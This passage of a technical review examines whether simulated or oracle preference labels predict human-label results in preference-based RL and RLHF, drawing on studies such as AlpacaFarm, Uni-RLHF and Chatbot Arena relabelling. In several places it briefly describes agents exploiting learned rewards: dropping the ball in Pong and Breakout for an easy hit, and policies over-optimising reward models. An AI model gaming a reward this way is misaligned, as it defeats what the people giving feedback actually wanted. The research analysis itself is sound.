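When both methods lose 20 points with people instead of the oracle, a researcher who chose A because of the oracle experiment still made the right choice. With unequal losses, A was the wrong choice, even though the average loss is only 11 points.

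The rate at which people and the oracle agree also can't show whether their labels would rank methods the same way. If they agree on 95% of pairs, the other 5% might all involve falls, and one method might depend on those pairs much more than another. Labels that match poorly can still produce the same ranking if most of the mismatches are near-ties. A test of ranking therefore needs at least two methods, each trained on both kinds of labels.

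### Early comparisons

Christiano and colleagues made the first comparison of human and oracle labels in deep reinforcement learning, using a single method. On the simulated robots, human labels were at best as efficient as oracle labels and at worst half as efficient, in which case 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 oracle labels. In most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels.

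Human labels worked better than oracle labels in two tasks. The instructions for Ant, a four-legged robot, told labellers to give priority to the robot standing upright, and this helped it learn to move. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely learns that passing earns points. People rewarded any progress towards passing, which researchers call reward shaping. Human labels failed in Q\*bert, where the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

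Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the oracle's results are averages over three or five runs. One of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the robot tasks.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method by also giving the agent recordings of an expert's play. It compared contractors' labels with an oracle's on nine games, using 3,400 or 6,800 labels. The human labels were better only in Beamrider, probably because of reward shaping. They were about as good as the oracle's in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

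People no longer had an advantage in Enduro, probably because the learning algorithm had changed. With oracle labels and no demonstrations, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 in that game and the 2018 algorithm scored up to 1,600. The human labels of 2017 had made up for an agent that explored badly. Changing only the learning algorithm can therefore change how human labels compare with oracle labels.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to separate two reasons why human labels might do worse than oracle labels. People make mistakes, and they may want something other than a high score. The researchers estimated the contractors' error rate at 5% to 10%, then trained agents on oracle labels with errors added at various rates. Errors at about the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

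In Pong and Breakout, more of the trouble came from a difference between the labellers' aims and the game's score. The labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This left agents stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress, so human shaping of the reward can hinder learning as well as help it.

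### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the question with far more people. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of labelling that ended at step 190,000. In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. The researchers dropped pairs with a "can't tell" majority and used 100 of the remaining pairs for training. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

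A perfect oracle labelled clips for a second set of policies. The first-round clips were identical for all three tasks and both kinds of labels, because no policy had yet received any information about its task. After that, each policy generated its own clips.

The table gives normalised returns, averaged over training. Each cell gives the result for people, then for the oracle.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
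|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Whole run | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

Human labels did better than oracle labels after one round, the two were level while labelling continued, and oracle labels did better once labelling had stopped. The early advantage is less impressive than it looks because every policy, including the one trained on the true reward, had trained for only another 20,000 steps by then. A ratio of 1.01 on running, the hardest task, may only mean that both robots could barely move.

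In the first round, the majority label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The gap in performance between the two policies was smallest on running, despite the weakest label match, and largest on walking, despite the strongest. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that policies can perform alike without a strong label match. But this conclusion rests on only three tasks, and the policies may have performed alike on running only because neither had learned much.

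### Ties and agreement

Ties account for some of the mismatches. The crowd declared many ties, but the oracle declared one only when two returns were exactly equal. This never happened in the first round, so every pair that a majority of the crowd called a tie counted as a mismatch. If, for example, the crowd had tied on 30% of the running pairs, a 58% match overall would mean that the crowd and the oracle agreed on 58 of every 70 pairs where the crowd had a preference, or 83%.

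Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties also explain the crowd's early advantage, because labelling two clumsy clips as a tie trained the reward model to treat them as about equally bad. Lee and colleagues' finding that an oracle with ties sometimes beat a perfect one supports this. A third condition, in which the oracle labelled close pairs as ties, would have tested the explanation directly.

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among the 50 people with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose during training from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the human-trained policies fell behind. The researchers' explanation is that people can no longer guide a policy well once its behaviour is close to the goal.

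The standing task doesn't fit that explanation well. Of the three tasks, it had the lowest label match with the oracle and the largest gap in final return, yet by the later rounds people mostly agreed with one another about which clip showed better standing. If they had found the clips hard to judge, they would have disagreed with one another too. Their agreement suggests that they shared a standard that differed from the reward function.

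Agreement was also a poor guide to which labels to use. In a separate test after the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Return on stand | Return on walk | Return on run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
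| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than random choice on two tasks, and its small lead on the running task was within the variation between runs. This is probably because people agree most when one clip is obviously better, and such pairs contain little information about finer differences. Mu and colleagues similarly found, using simulated labels, that choosing only the easiest pairs reduced their method's success. Only 173 pairs were usable in the first round, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them.

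### Does this justify developing methods with an oracle?

Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using oracles to develop methods and test their components. They also warn that conclusions about how well a method performs may not carry over to people, and this warning is better supported than the first claim.

Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning method. Their experiment shows how that method responds to a change of labeller, but not whether another method would have lost more, less or the same amount of performance. It therefore doesn't test whether methods rank in the same order under oracle and human labels, which matters because developing a method involves comparing versions of it.

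A majority of 50 is also much more reliable than the labels most projects can afford. If each person independently chooses the better clip 60% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time, with ties broken at random. Voting removes most random errors but not the errors that people share. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people's common standard differs from the reward function, but a poor guide to what happens when one tired person labels each pair once.

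The reward function that supplied the oracle's labels also scored the policies trained on human labels. A method that learned people's wishes perfectly would therefore lose points if those wishes differed slightly from the reward function. For example, the policy trained on human labels to walk instead runs, since both feet leave the ground at once. The policy trained to run may not do so, and Metcalf and colleagues note that the two may have been swapped. Neither issue is apparent from the returns of 0.71 and 0.48.

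A policy can score low on the oracle's reward because the reward model failed to learn what people wanted, or because it learned this well and people wanted something other than what the oracle rewards. Suppose the reward function counts only speed and gives the fastest possible gait a score of 100, but people prefer a smooth gait that is 10% slower. A policy that gives them exactly what they want scores 90, so it looks worse than a policy trained on oracle labels that makes some errors and scores 95.

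Rankings of methods can be distorted in the same way. A method that uses only half of the information in people's labels may score higher than one that uses all of it, if the reward function leaves out the other half. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge is harder to judge. It scored badly in the game but avoided the deaths that labellers had penalised, and the score doesn't show whether those labellers would have been satisfied with it.

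Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing a reward function based on what people can see. The standard robot tasks penalise strong joint forces, which don't show in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty.

### Several methods, two kinds of labels

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 paid crowdworkers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They trained policies offline on crowd labels and on oracle labels. Their study comes much closer to testing how methods rank under each kind of label, because it combined two kinds of reward model with three offline learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). One reward model was a simple network that scores each step separately, and the other was a transformer that reads a sequence of steps and gives some more weight than others.

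These are the average scores on nine datasets from three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Learning algorithm and reward model | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
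| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

TD3BC with the simple network ranked first of the six combinations of algorithm and reward model with oracle labels, but fifth with crowd labels. Five of the 15 comparisons between pairs of combinations changed direction, all involving TD3BC. With either IQL or CQL, the better of the two reward models was the same under both kinds of labels. With TD3BC, the simple network scored more than 11 points higher than the other reward model with oracle labels, but 20 points lower with crowd labels. A researcher who had tested TD3BC only with an oracle would therefore have recommended the reward model that did worse with the crowd's labels.

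Each average covers only three seeds per dataset, and some results varied widely between seeds. On one Walker dataset, the simple network with TD3BC and crowd labels scored 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. Even so, the reported spreads imply standard errors of roughly 2 points for the oracle gap and 6 for the crowd gap, so chance variation between seeds probably doesn't explain the reversal. Each dataset had only one set of crowd labels, so a second crowd might still give a different result.

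The ranking changed even though the crowd's labels were unusually good. Yuan and colleagues cleaned them more than many projects would. They showed workers five worked examples, checked their labels against a small set of expert labels and discarded work that fell below a threshold. On one driving task, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98%.

On five Atari games, Yuan and colleagues found crowd labels at least as good as the oracle's. Three of the differences were tiny, but in Breakout the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with oracle labels. Ibarz and colleagues had found that oracle labels did better in the same game. One plausible reason is that Ibarz and colleagues' agent could discover the trick of dropping the ball, while an offline policy stays close to the behaviour in its data.

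The researchers scored three driving tasks by how often the car reached its destination, which avoids the problem of scoring with the oracle's reward. The reward function combined eight terms, which they had adjusted repeatedly. Averaged over the tasks, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for oracle labels and 70% for the reward function itself. The crowd labels' biggest advantage over oracle labels was on a left turn across a junction, where the success rates were 70% and 52%. In one recorded case, the policy trained on the reward function hit the car in front, while the crowd-trained policy stopped and waited for it to move. Yuan and colleagues suspect that oracle labels are short-sighted, which would fit the evidence that people judge by regret.

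### A baseline that suffered from oracle labels

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared three methods under both kinds of labels. Their own method, DPPO, trains a policy directly on preferences. The two baselines used the Preference Transformer, a transformer reward model like the one above, with IQL or CQL. With 100 to 500 human labels per task, the average scores were:

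| Human labels | DPPO | Transformer with IQL | Transformer with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robot-movement datasets | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Two pen-turning datasets | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Two kitchen datasets | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

When An and colleagues switched from human to oracle labels, DPPO and the IQL baseline did about as well as before, but the CQL baseline fell sharply. DPPO still ranked first on average, but the margins between methods were misleading. With human labels, the CQL baseline was less than 6 points behind the IQL baseline on robot movement, and a reader who saw only the oracle results would have thought it far weaker. The oracle labels made the CQL baseline look worse, whereas researchers usually worry that they make methods look better.

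Yuan and colleagues tested nearly the same combination and found no such fall. On the six movement datasets that both studies used, their transformer with CQL averaged 51.0 with oracle labels and 52.8 with crowd labels. Differences in code, settings or labellers can evidently change how much a method depends on the source of its labels, so a single study can't establish that one method is sensitive to label source and another isn't.

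In smaller tests, methods have kept their rankings when people replaced the oracle. R4 still beat the other rating-based method with eight people as labellers, and CLARIFY still beat OPRL in Mu and colleagues' test. Each test compared only two methods, one of which the researchers had designed.

### A method that starts from ten labels

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced VOTP, a method that needs very few human judgements. It starts with ten labelled pairs of clips. A video model trained on footage of everyday human activity turns every clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar numbers. VOTP then matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections so that the total difference between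 matched items is as small as possible. It uses these matches to guess preferences for thousands of new pairs.

With so few labels, a difference between people and an oracle could affect the whole dataset. Luu and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, with five seeds each. The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier study, and four people from outside robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks.

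| Dataset | Oracle labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The paper's table gives the plate and sweeping tasks the same oracle score and the same standard deviation, 5.4. The main results also give both tasks the same mean, 57.6, but with standard deviations of 5.4 and 7.4. The repeated 5.4 therefore looks like a copying error, though probably a harmless one, since the averages are unaffected.

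The small drop in the average score with human labels comes entirely from the two Walker datasets. On the other five, the mean is 75.2 with oracle labels and 75.6 with human ones. Luu and colleagues describe the Walker result as a slight drop, which understates a fall from 108.1 to 90.8 on one of the datasets. When they set every reward to zero on that dataset, they still scored 100.7, much as Shin and colleagues found with constant rewards. Learning from the human labels therefore gave a worse result on this dataset than using no labels.

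Human labels had the advantage on another dataset, Hopper medium-replay. Even large numbers of oracle labels were ineffective there for all the methods, so Luu and colleagues used human labels for it in their main comparison. Using IQL on the same data, Yuan and colleagues found that the better source of labels depended on the reward model. Crowd labels beat oracle labels with the simple network (87.1 against 70.1) but did far worse with the transformer (22.7 against 64.4).

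VOTP had the highest average score in the main comparison, which used oracle labels on seven of its eight datasets. The test with human labels on those tasks included only VOTP, so it doesn't show whether VOTP would still lead if the other methods also used human labels. On Walker medium-expert, three other methods scored more than 100 with oracle labels, but their scores might have dropped as much as VOTP's did if they had trained on human labels.

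### Designing a small human check

A researcher with a promising oracle result can test whether the ranking of methods holds with human labels without hiring 2,000 people. The test should compare the new method with at least its two strongest rivals, on tasks where a constant reward does badly. The researcher should write down the oracle experiment's ranking as a prediction before collecting any human labels.

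Where possible, all the methods should learn from the same queries, each labelled by both people and the oracle. The researcher can then measure directly how well the two sets of labels match, and no method gains from a lucky choice of clips. Sharing queries also saves a lot of labelling. If ten people each give 200 labels on each of two tasks, at seven seconds a label, each person works for about 47 minutes. Separate labels for three methods would take each person two hours and twenty minutes. Methods that choose their own queries do need separate labels for a full test, but the researcher can still share the first round of queries, as Metcalf and colleagues did.

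Participants should come from outside the research team, since its members know the reward function and often hope for a particular result. The instructions should describe the goal in ordinary words. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling, and to judge only what they saw in the clip. They also offered separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", which lets the researcher keep real ties and discard comparisons the labeller couldn't judge. People can learn the reward function from very detailed instructions, which can make the oracle look more realistic than it is. Filtering out people who disagree with the oracle also makes it look too realistic, so a study that filters should report the unfiltered result as well.

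Training a separate reward model on each person's labels is best, because each person then provides a separate test of the ranking. Pooling everyone's labels into one reward model would hide how much the result varies between people. If method A beats method B for nine of ten people, a sign test gives p = 0.02, but for eight of ten, p is 0.11. A test with ten people can therefore confirm a large lead but not a small one.

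People should also judge how the trained policies behave. Evaluators can watch videos of two policies side by side and choose the one that does the task better, without knowing which method produced which. Yuan and colleagues ran a very small test of this kind, in which five people ranked three videos of a walking robot by how human its movement looked. All five picked the intended video as the most human, and four picked the intended video as the least human. It takes about 200 comparisons to reliably distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split. These comparisons should cover policies from many seeds and participants, because 200 videos of one policy reveal little about the method that trained it.

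The evaluators should include the people who gave the labels, because they know what they wanted, and people who gave none, to show whether others want the same thing. The videos should also show policies trained on oracle labels. If people prefer the human-trained policies even though the reward function scores them lower, the reward function omits something people care about. If people agree with the reward function that the oracle-trained policies are better, the problem is in the human labels or how the method uses them. The researcher can then relabel the shared queries with an oracle that declares ties, or one with the participants' measured error rate, to see whether a better simulated annotator would have predicted the result.

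## Testing oracle results against people in language tasks

In most oracle experiments on language models, the same model supplies the labels and judges the results. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the first thorough test of whether conclusions from such experiments hold when people do both. They compared training methods in simulation, then used several of the same methods to train models on human labels and had people judge the results.

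### Simulated annotators that disagree

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, on 10,000 sample answers. The model then wrote two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators then chose between the responses.

People often disagree, but GPT-4 with a single prompt gives answers that hardly vary, so the researchers built a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts used different examples and formats, and two explicitly asked for a preference for long or short answers. The researchers also flipped 25% of the pool's choices at random for training labels, but not for judging finished models, since uniform flips don't change the order of win rates.

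The table compares these annotators with people. Its last column shows how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Annotator | Match with the majority of three people | Disagreement with its own majority |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 66% | 35% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 10% |
| Pool of 13 | 65% | 26% |
| Pool of 13 with flips | 57.5% | 43% |

The 57.5% follows from the pool's 65%, since 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%. The flips made the simulated annotators worse by the usual measure of quality.

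More recent evidence suggests that consistency varies between language models. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found GPT-4o far more consistent than human evaluators, but Llama 3.1 70B only slightly more so.

### Why the simulation needed errors

When Dubois and colleagues optimised responses against a reward model trained on human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, as the gold score had in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell. Those labels also made choosing the best of 1,024 responses look much better than PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), although PPO was the better method with human labels.

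The label flips mattered more than the variety of annotators. Without them, the win rate kept rising for the pool of annotators as well as for the single prompt. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with noise-free labels, so label errors aren't its only cause. But most of their proxy reward models were much smaller than AlpacaFarm's, and they sampled up to 60,000 responses instead of 1,024.

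Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced a decline. The simulator reproduces over-optimisation because they tuned it to do so. This tuning also makes the simulator's ranking of methods a slightly weaker test, since the amount of noise affects whether PPO beats best-of-1024.

### What carried over to people

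Ten systems have both a simulated and a human win rate against Davinci003. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, is 0.98. Four of the ten were existing models, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, whose large differences in quality made them easy to rank. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94:

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
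|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 sample answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 sample answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Fine-tuning on sample answers uses no preference labels, so only four of these methods can be used to test the effect of changing the labels. Those four ranked in the same order with both sets of labels, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

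The researchers left two methods that had done badly in simulation out of the human test. The test could therefore show that a method's simulated results were too favourable, but not that the excluded methods had been wrongly rejected. The researchers also dropped a crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which may have made the human labels look slightly more like the simulated ones.

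The best settings differed between human and simulated labels. For PPO's penalty on KL divergence, Dubois and colleagues settled on a coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute such differences to the scale of the learned rewards. If all the rewards shrink to a tenth, the coefficient must shrink by the same factor to keep the same balance. Flipping labels shrinks the rewards. With 25% of labels flipped, even the most clearly preferred response wins only 75% of the time, which fits a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. The methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of label, but they were tuned separately for each, so the result doesn't show that the order would stay the same if a researcher reused the simulated settings with human labels.

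Absolute win rates differed too. In simulation, ChatGPT scored 61.4%, almost 15 points more than PPO, but people put PPO 2 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour text from their own underlying model, which may have helped ChatGPT.

A large gain in simulation can disappear when people judge the same model. PPO with the noisy simulated labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but when people judged the models, the win rate was 44% before PPO and 43% after. A PPO model trained on the more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of the comparisons people judged, even though the noisy labels were better for comparing methods.

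### Relabelling 155,577 human comparisons

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested how well a newer language model could replace human labels. They took 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two unnamed chatbots, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel every pair. The model's choice matched the visitor's 68% of the time.

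The researchers made two pairs of datasets from these labels. One pair has 77,000 human and 77,000 Gemini labels, so only the source of the labels differs. The other has 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini labels, because synthetic labels are cheaper. They trained reward models with half a billion parameters and tested them on 547 human votes about expert-level prompts.

The 45,000 human labels gave a lower test loss than the 110,000 Gemini labels. Combining the two sets was better than using the Gemini labels alone, but no better than using the human labels alone. Driss and colleagues also compare equal-sized sets, but they plot the loss curves without stating the final values. Human labels presumably do better there too, since they gave a lower loss with fewer than half as many examples.

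The researchers then used 3,000 other human-labelled expert comparisons to learn a weight for each training example. With these weights, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human labels, and the combination did best. Gemini's labels evidently contained useful information, but the method needed human labels to extract it.

These results measure loss rather than accuracy, and one reward model can have a higher loss than another while being equally accurate. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. A reward model that gives A a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives A a 95% chance has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than guessing (0.69). Both models choose A, so they are right equally often. A language model that labels very consistently could make a reward model overconfident in this way, so the higher loss doesn't show that the reward model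 ranks answers less accurately. The test votes also came from the same website as the human training labels, which favoured those labels.

### What a 68% match means

A match of 68% could come from a very good judge or a poor one, depending on how often two people agree. If people and the judge make independent errors, the formula that converts agreement into an error rate gives these results:

| Agreement between two people | How often a person is right | How often the judge is right |
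|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 90% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 72% | 83% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% |

Driss and colleagues don't report how often two visitors agree on their pairs, so it is unclear which row is correct. *VisionArena* (2024), which studied votes on chatbot answers about images, found that, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked to choose again repeated only 68% of their own choices.

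*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports higher agreement rates, but they come from uneven contests and are a poor standard for ordinary pairs. Visitors agreed with experts on 73% to 83% of pairs, experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%, and GPT-4 agreed with visitors on 76%. Every pair set GPT-4-Turbo against one of two weaker models, and visitors favoured GPT-4-Turbo about 76% of the time against one and 81% against the other. Someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo, without reading the answers, would have matched visitors roughly as often as the GPT-4 judge did.

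Always choosing the longer answer would also do better than guessing on Driss and colleagues' data. It would match people almost 60% of the time, because the preferred answer was shorter in 40% of pairs. Gemini's 68% is only about 8 points better than choosing by character count, though it may also be only a few points below what another person would achieve.

Researchers can resolve this uncertainty by having people relabel the same pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* did this for pairs whose labels people had already checked. On uncontroversial pairs, new human labels matched the originals 81% of the time, and language-model labels matched them 75% of the time. On potentially controversial pairs, the rates were 76% and 63%, so the language model's disadvantage grew from 6 points to 13, which a single match rate for all pairs would not show.

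The comparison must also measure people and the judge in the same way. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports that a language model judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two individual people agreed only 56% of the time. A majority is more predictable than one person, so those figures exaggerate the model's advantage. The study also made a fairer comparison by removing one person at a time. In 84% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did.

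The order in which a judge sees the answers also affects how often it agrees with people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement rose from 63% to 69% when the answer people preferred moved from first place to second.

Even with a human baseline, the match rate doesn't show which labels are better for training. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), labels based on a model's scores also matched people's labels about 68% of the time. On the pairs where the labels differed, training on the model's labels gave better results than training on the human ones.

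### Which test of a reward model predicts human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked which quick measures of a reward model predict how much people will like the language model trained with it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 chatbots and 6,120 voters. It also contains mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers.

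To test the measures, the researchers used nine reward models as labellers. Each scored 16 Llama 3.1 8B responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response picked at random became the rejected one. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains directly on preferences. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

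The best predictor of the final human scores was pairwise accuracy, the share of individual human choices that the reward model gets right. Its correlation with those scores was 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the final scores, and results on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of reward models, correlated negatively with them.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the same study, give the measures for hard prompts. The last column is the human score after training, on a scale like chess ratings:

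| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with human ranking of chatbots | Human score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
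| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

Llama scored 1,178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models gave no improvement. Skywork Gemma 27B had the best ranking of chatbots but the lowest pairwise accuracy. This is possible because errors on individual pairs can cancel out in the average over many answers that determines a chatbot's rank, but training uses the labels one pair at a time.

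The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories where a reward model had low accuracy. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one area.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best measure's correlation is probably somewhat inflated. They used one base model and one training method, and note that PPO may require different things of a reward model.

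In AlpacaFarm, the single GPT-4 prompt matched people better than the noisy pool did, but it put PPO and best-of-1024 in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a simulator for comparing methods, though it is a reasonable way to choose a labeller for training a model that people will use.

### Little has followed AlpacaFarm

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated AlpacaFarm's full test, which trained several methods on both kinds of labels and had people judge the human-trained models. Recent studies usually involve people at only one stage. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) trained models with DPO and two related methods on comparisons from 227 people, but evaluated them on benchmarks judged by language models. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) had people compare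 the results of several methods, but its blind survey had only 107 samples.

Other studies simulate even more of the process. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) created its "AI" labels by randomly flipping 40% of human ones, so they don't reproduce any pattern in a real model's mistakes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used a simulator both to provide labels and to judge the results. It found that far fewer labels were needed, but this has not been tested with people.

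Some human checks don't test whether automatic labels would put training methods in the right order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared automatic rankings with Chatbot Arena's, but it ranked finished chatbots. *RLHS* (2025) checked only the labels themselves. It asked 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and its simulated choice matched the majority every time. However, a labeller that matched the majority on only 75% of all scenarios would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries.

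Researchers can use a simulated ranking to shortlist language-model methods. The direct human evidence for this covers four methods of learning from preferences, one 7-billion-parameter model and simple single-turn instructions. It doesn't cover DPO, which had no human-label run in AlpacaFarm, or cases where the learner is as capable as the labeller. Researchers still need to retune settings such as the KL coefficient on human labels, and they shouldn't present simulated win rates as estimates of human win rates.

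A human check of the shortlist can be fairly cheap. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 to label their 10,000 training pairs and $242 to evaluate each model on 805 instructions. At those prices, checking three methods would cost about $3,700 before any tuning. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so two methods would need to differ by roughly five points for a clear result. PPO led best-of-1024 by 4.4 points in AlpacaFarm's human test, so even its first place is slightly uncertain.
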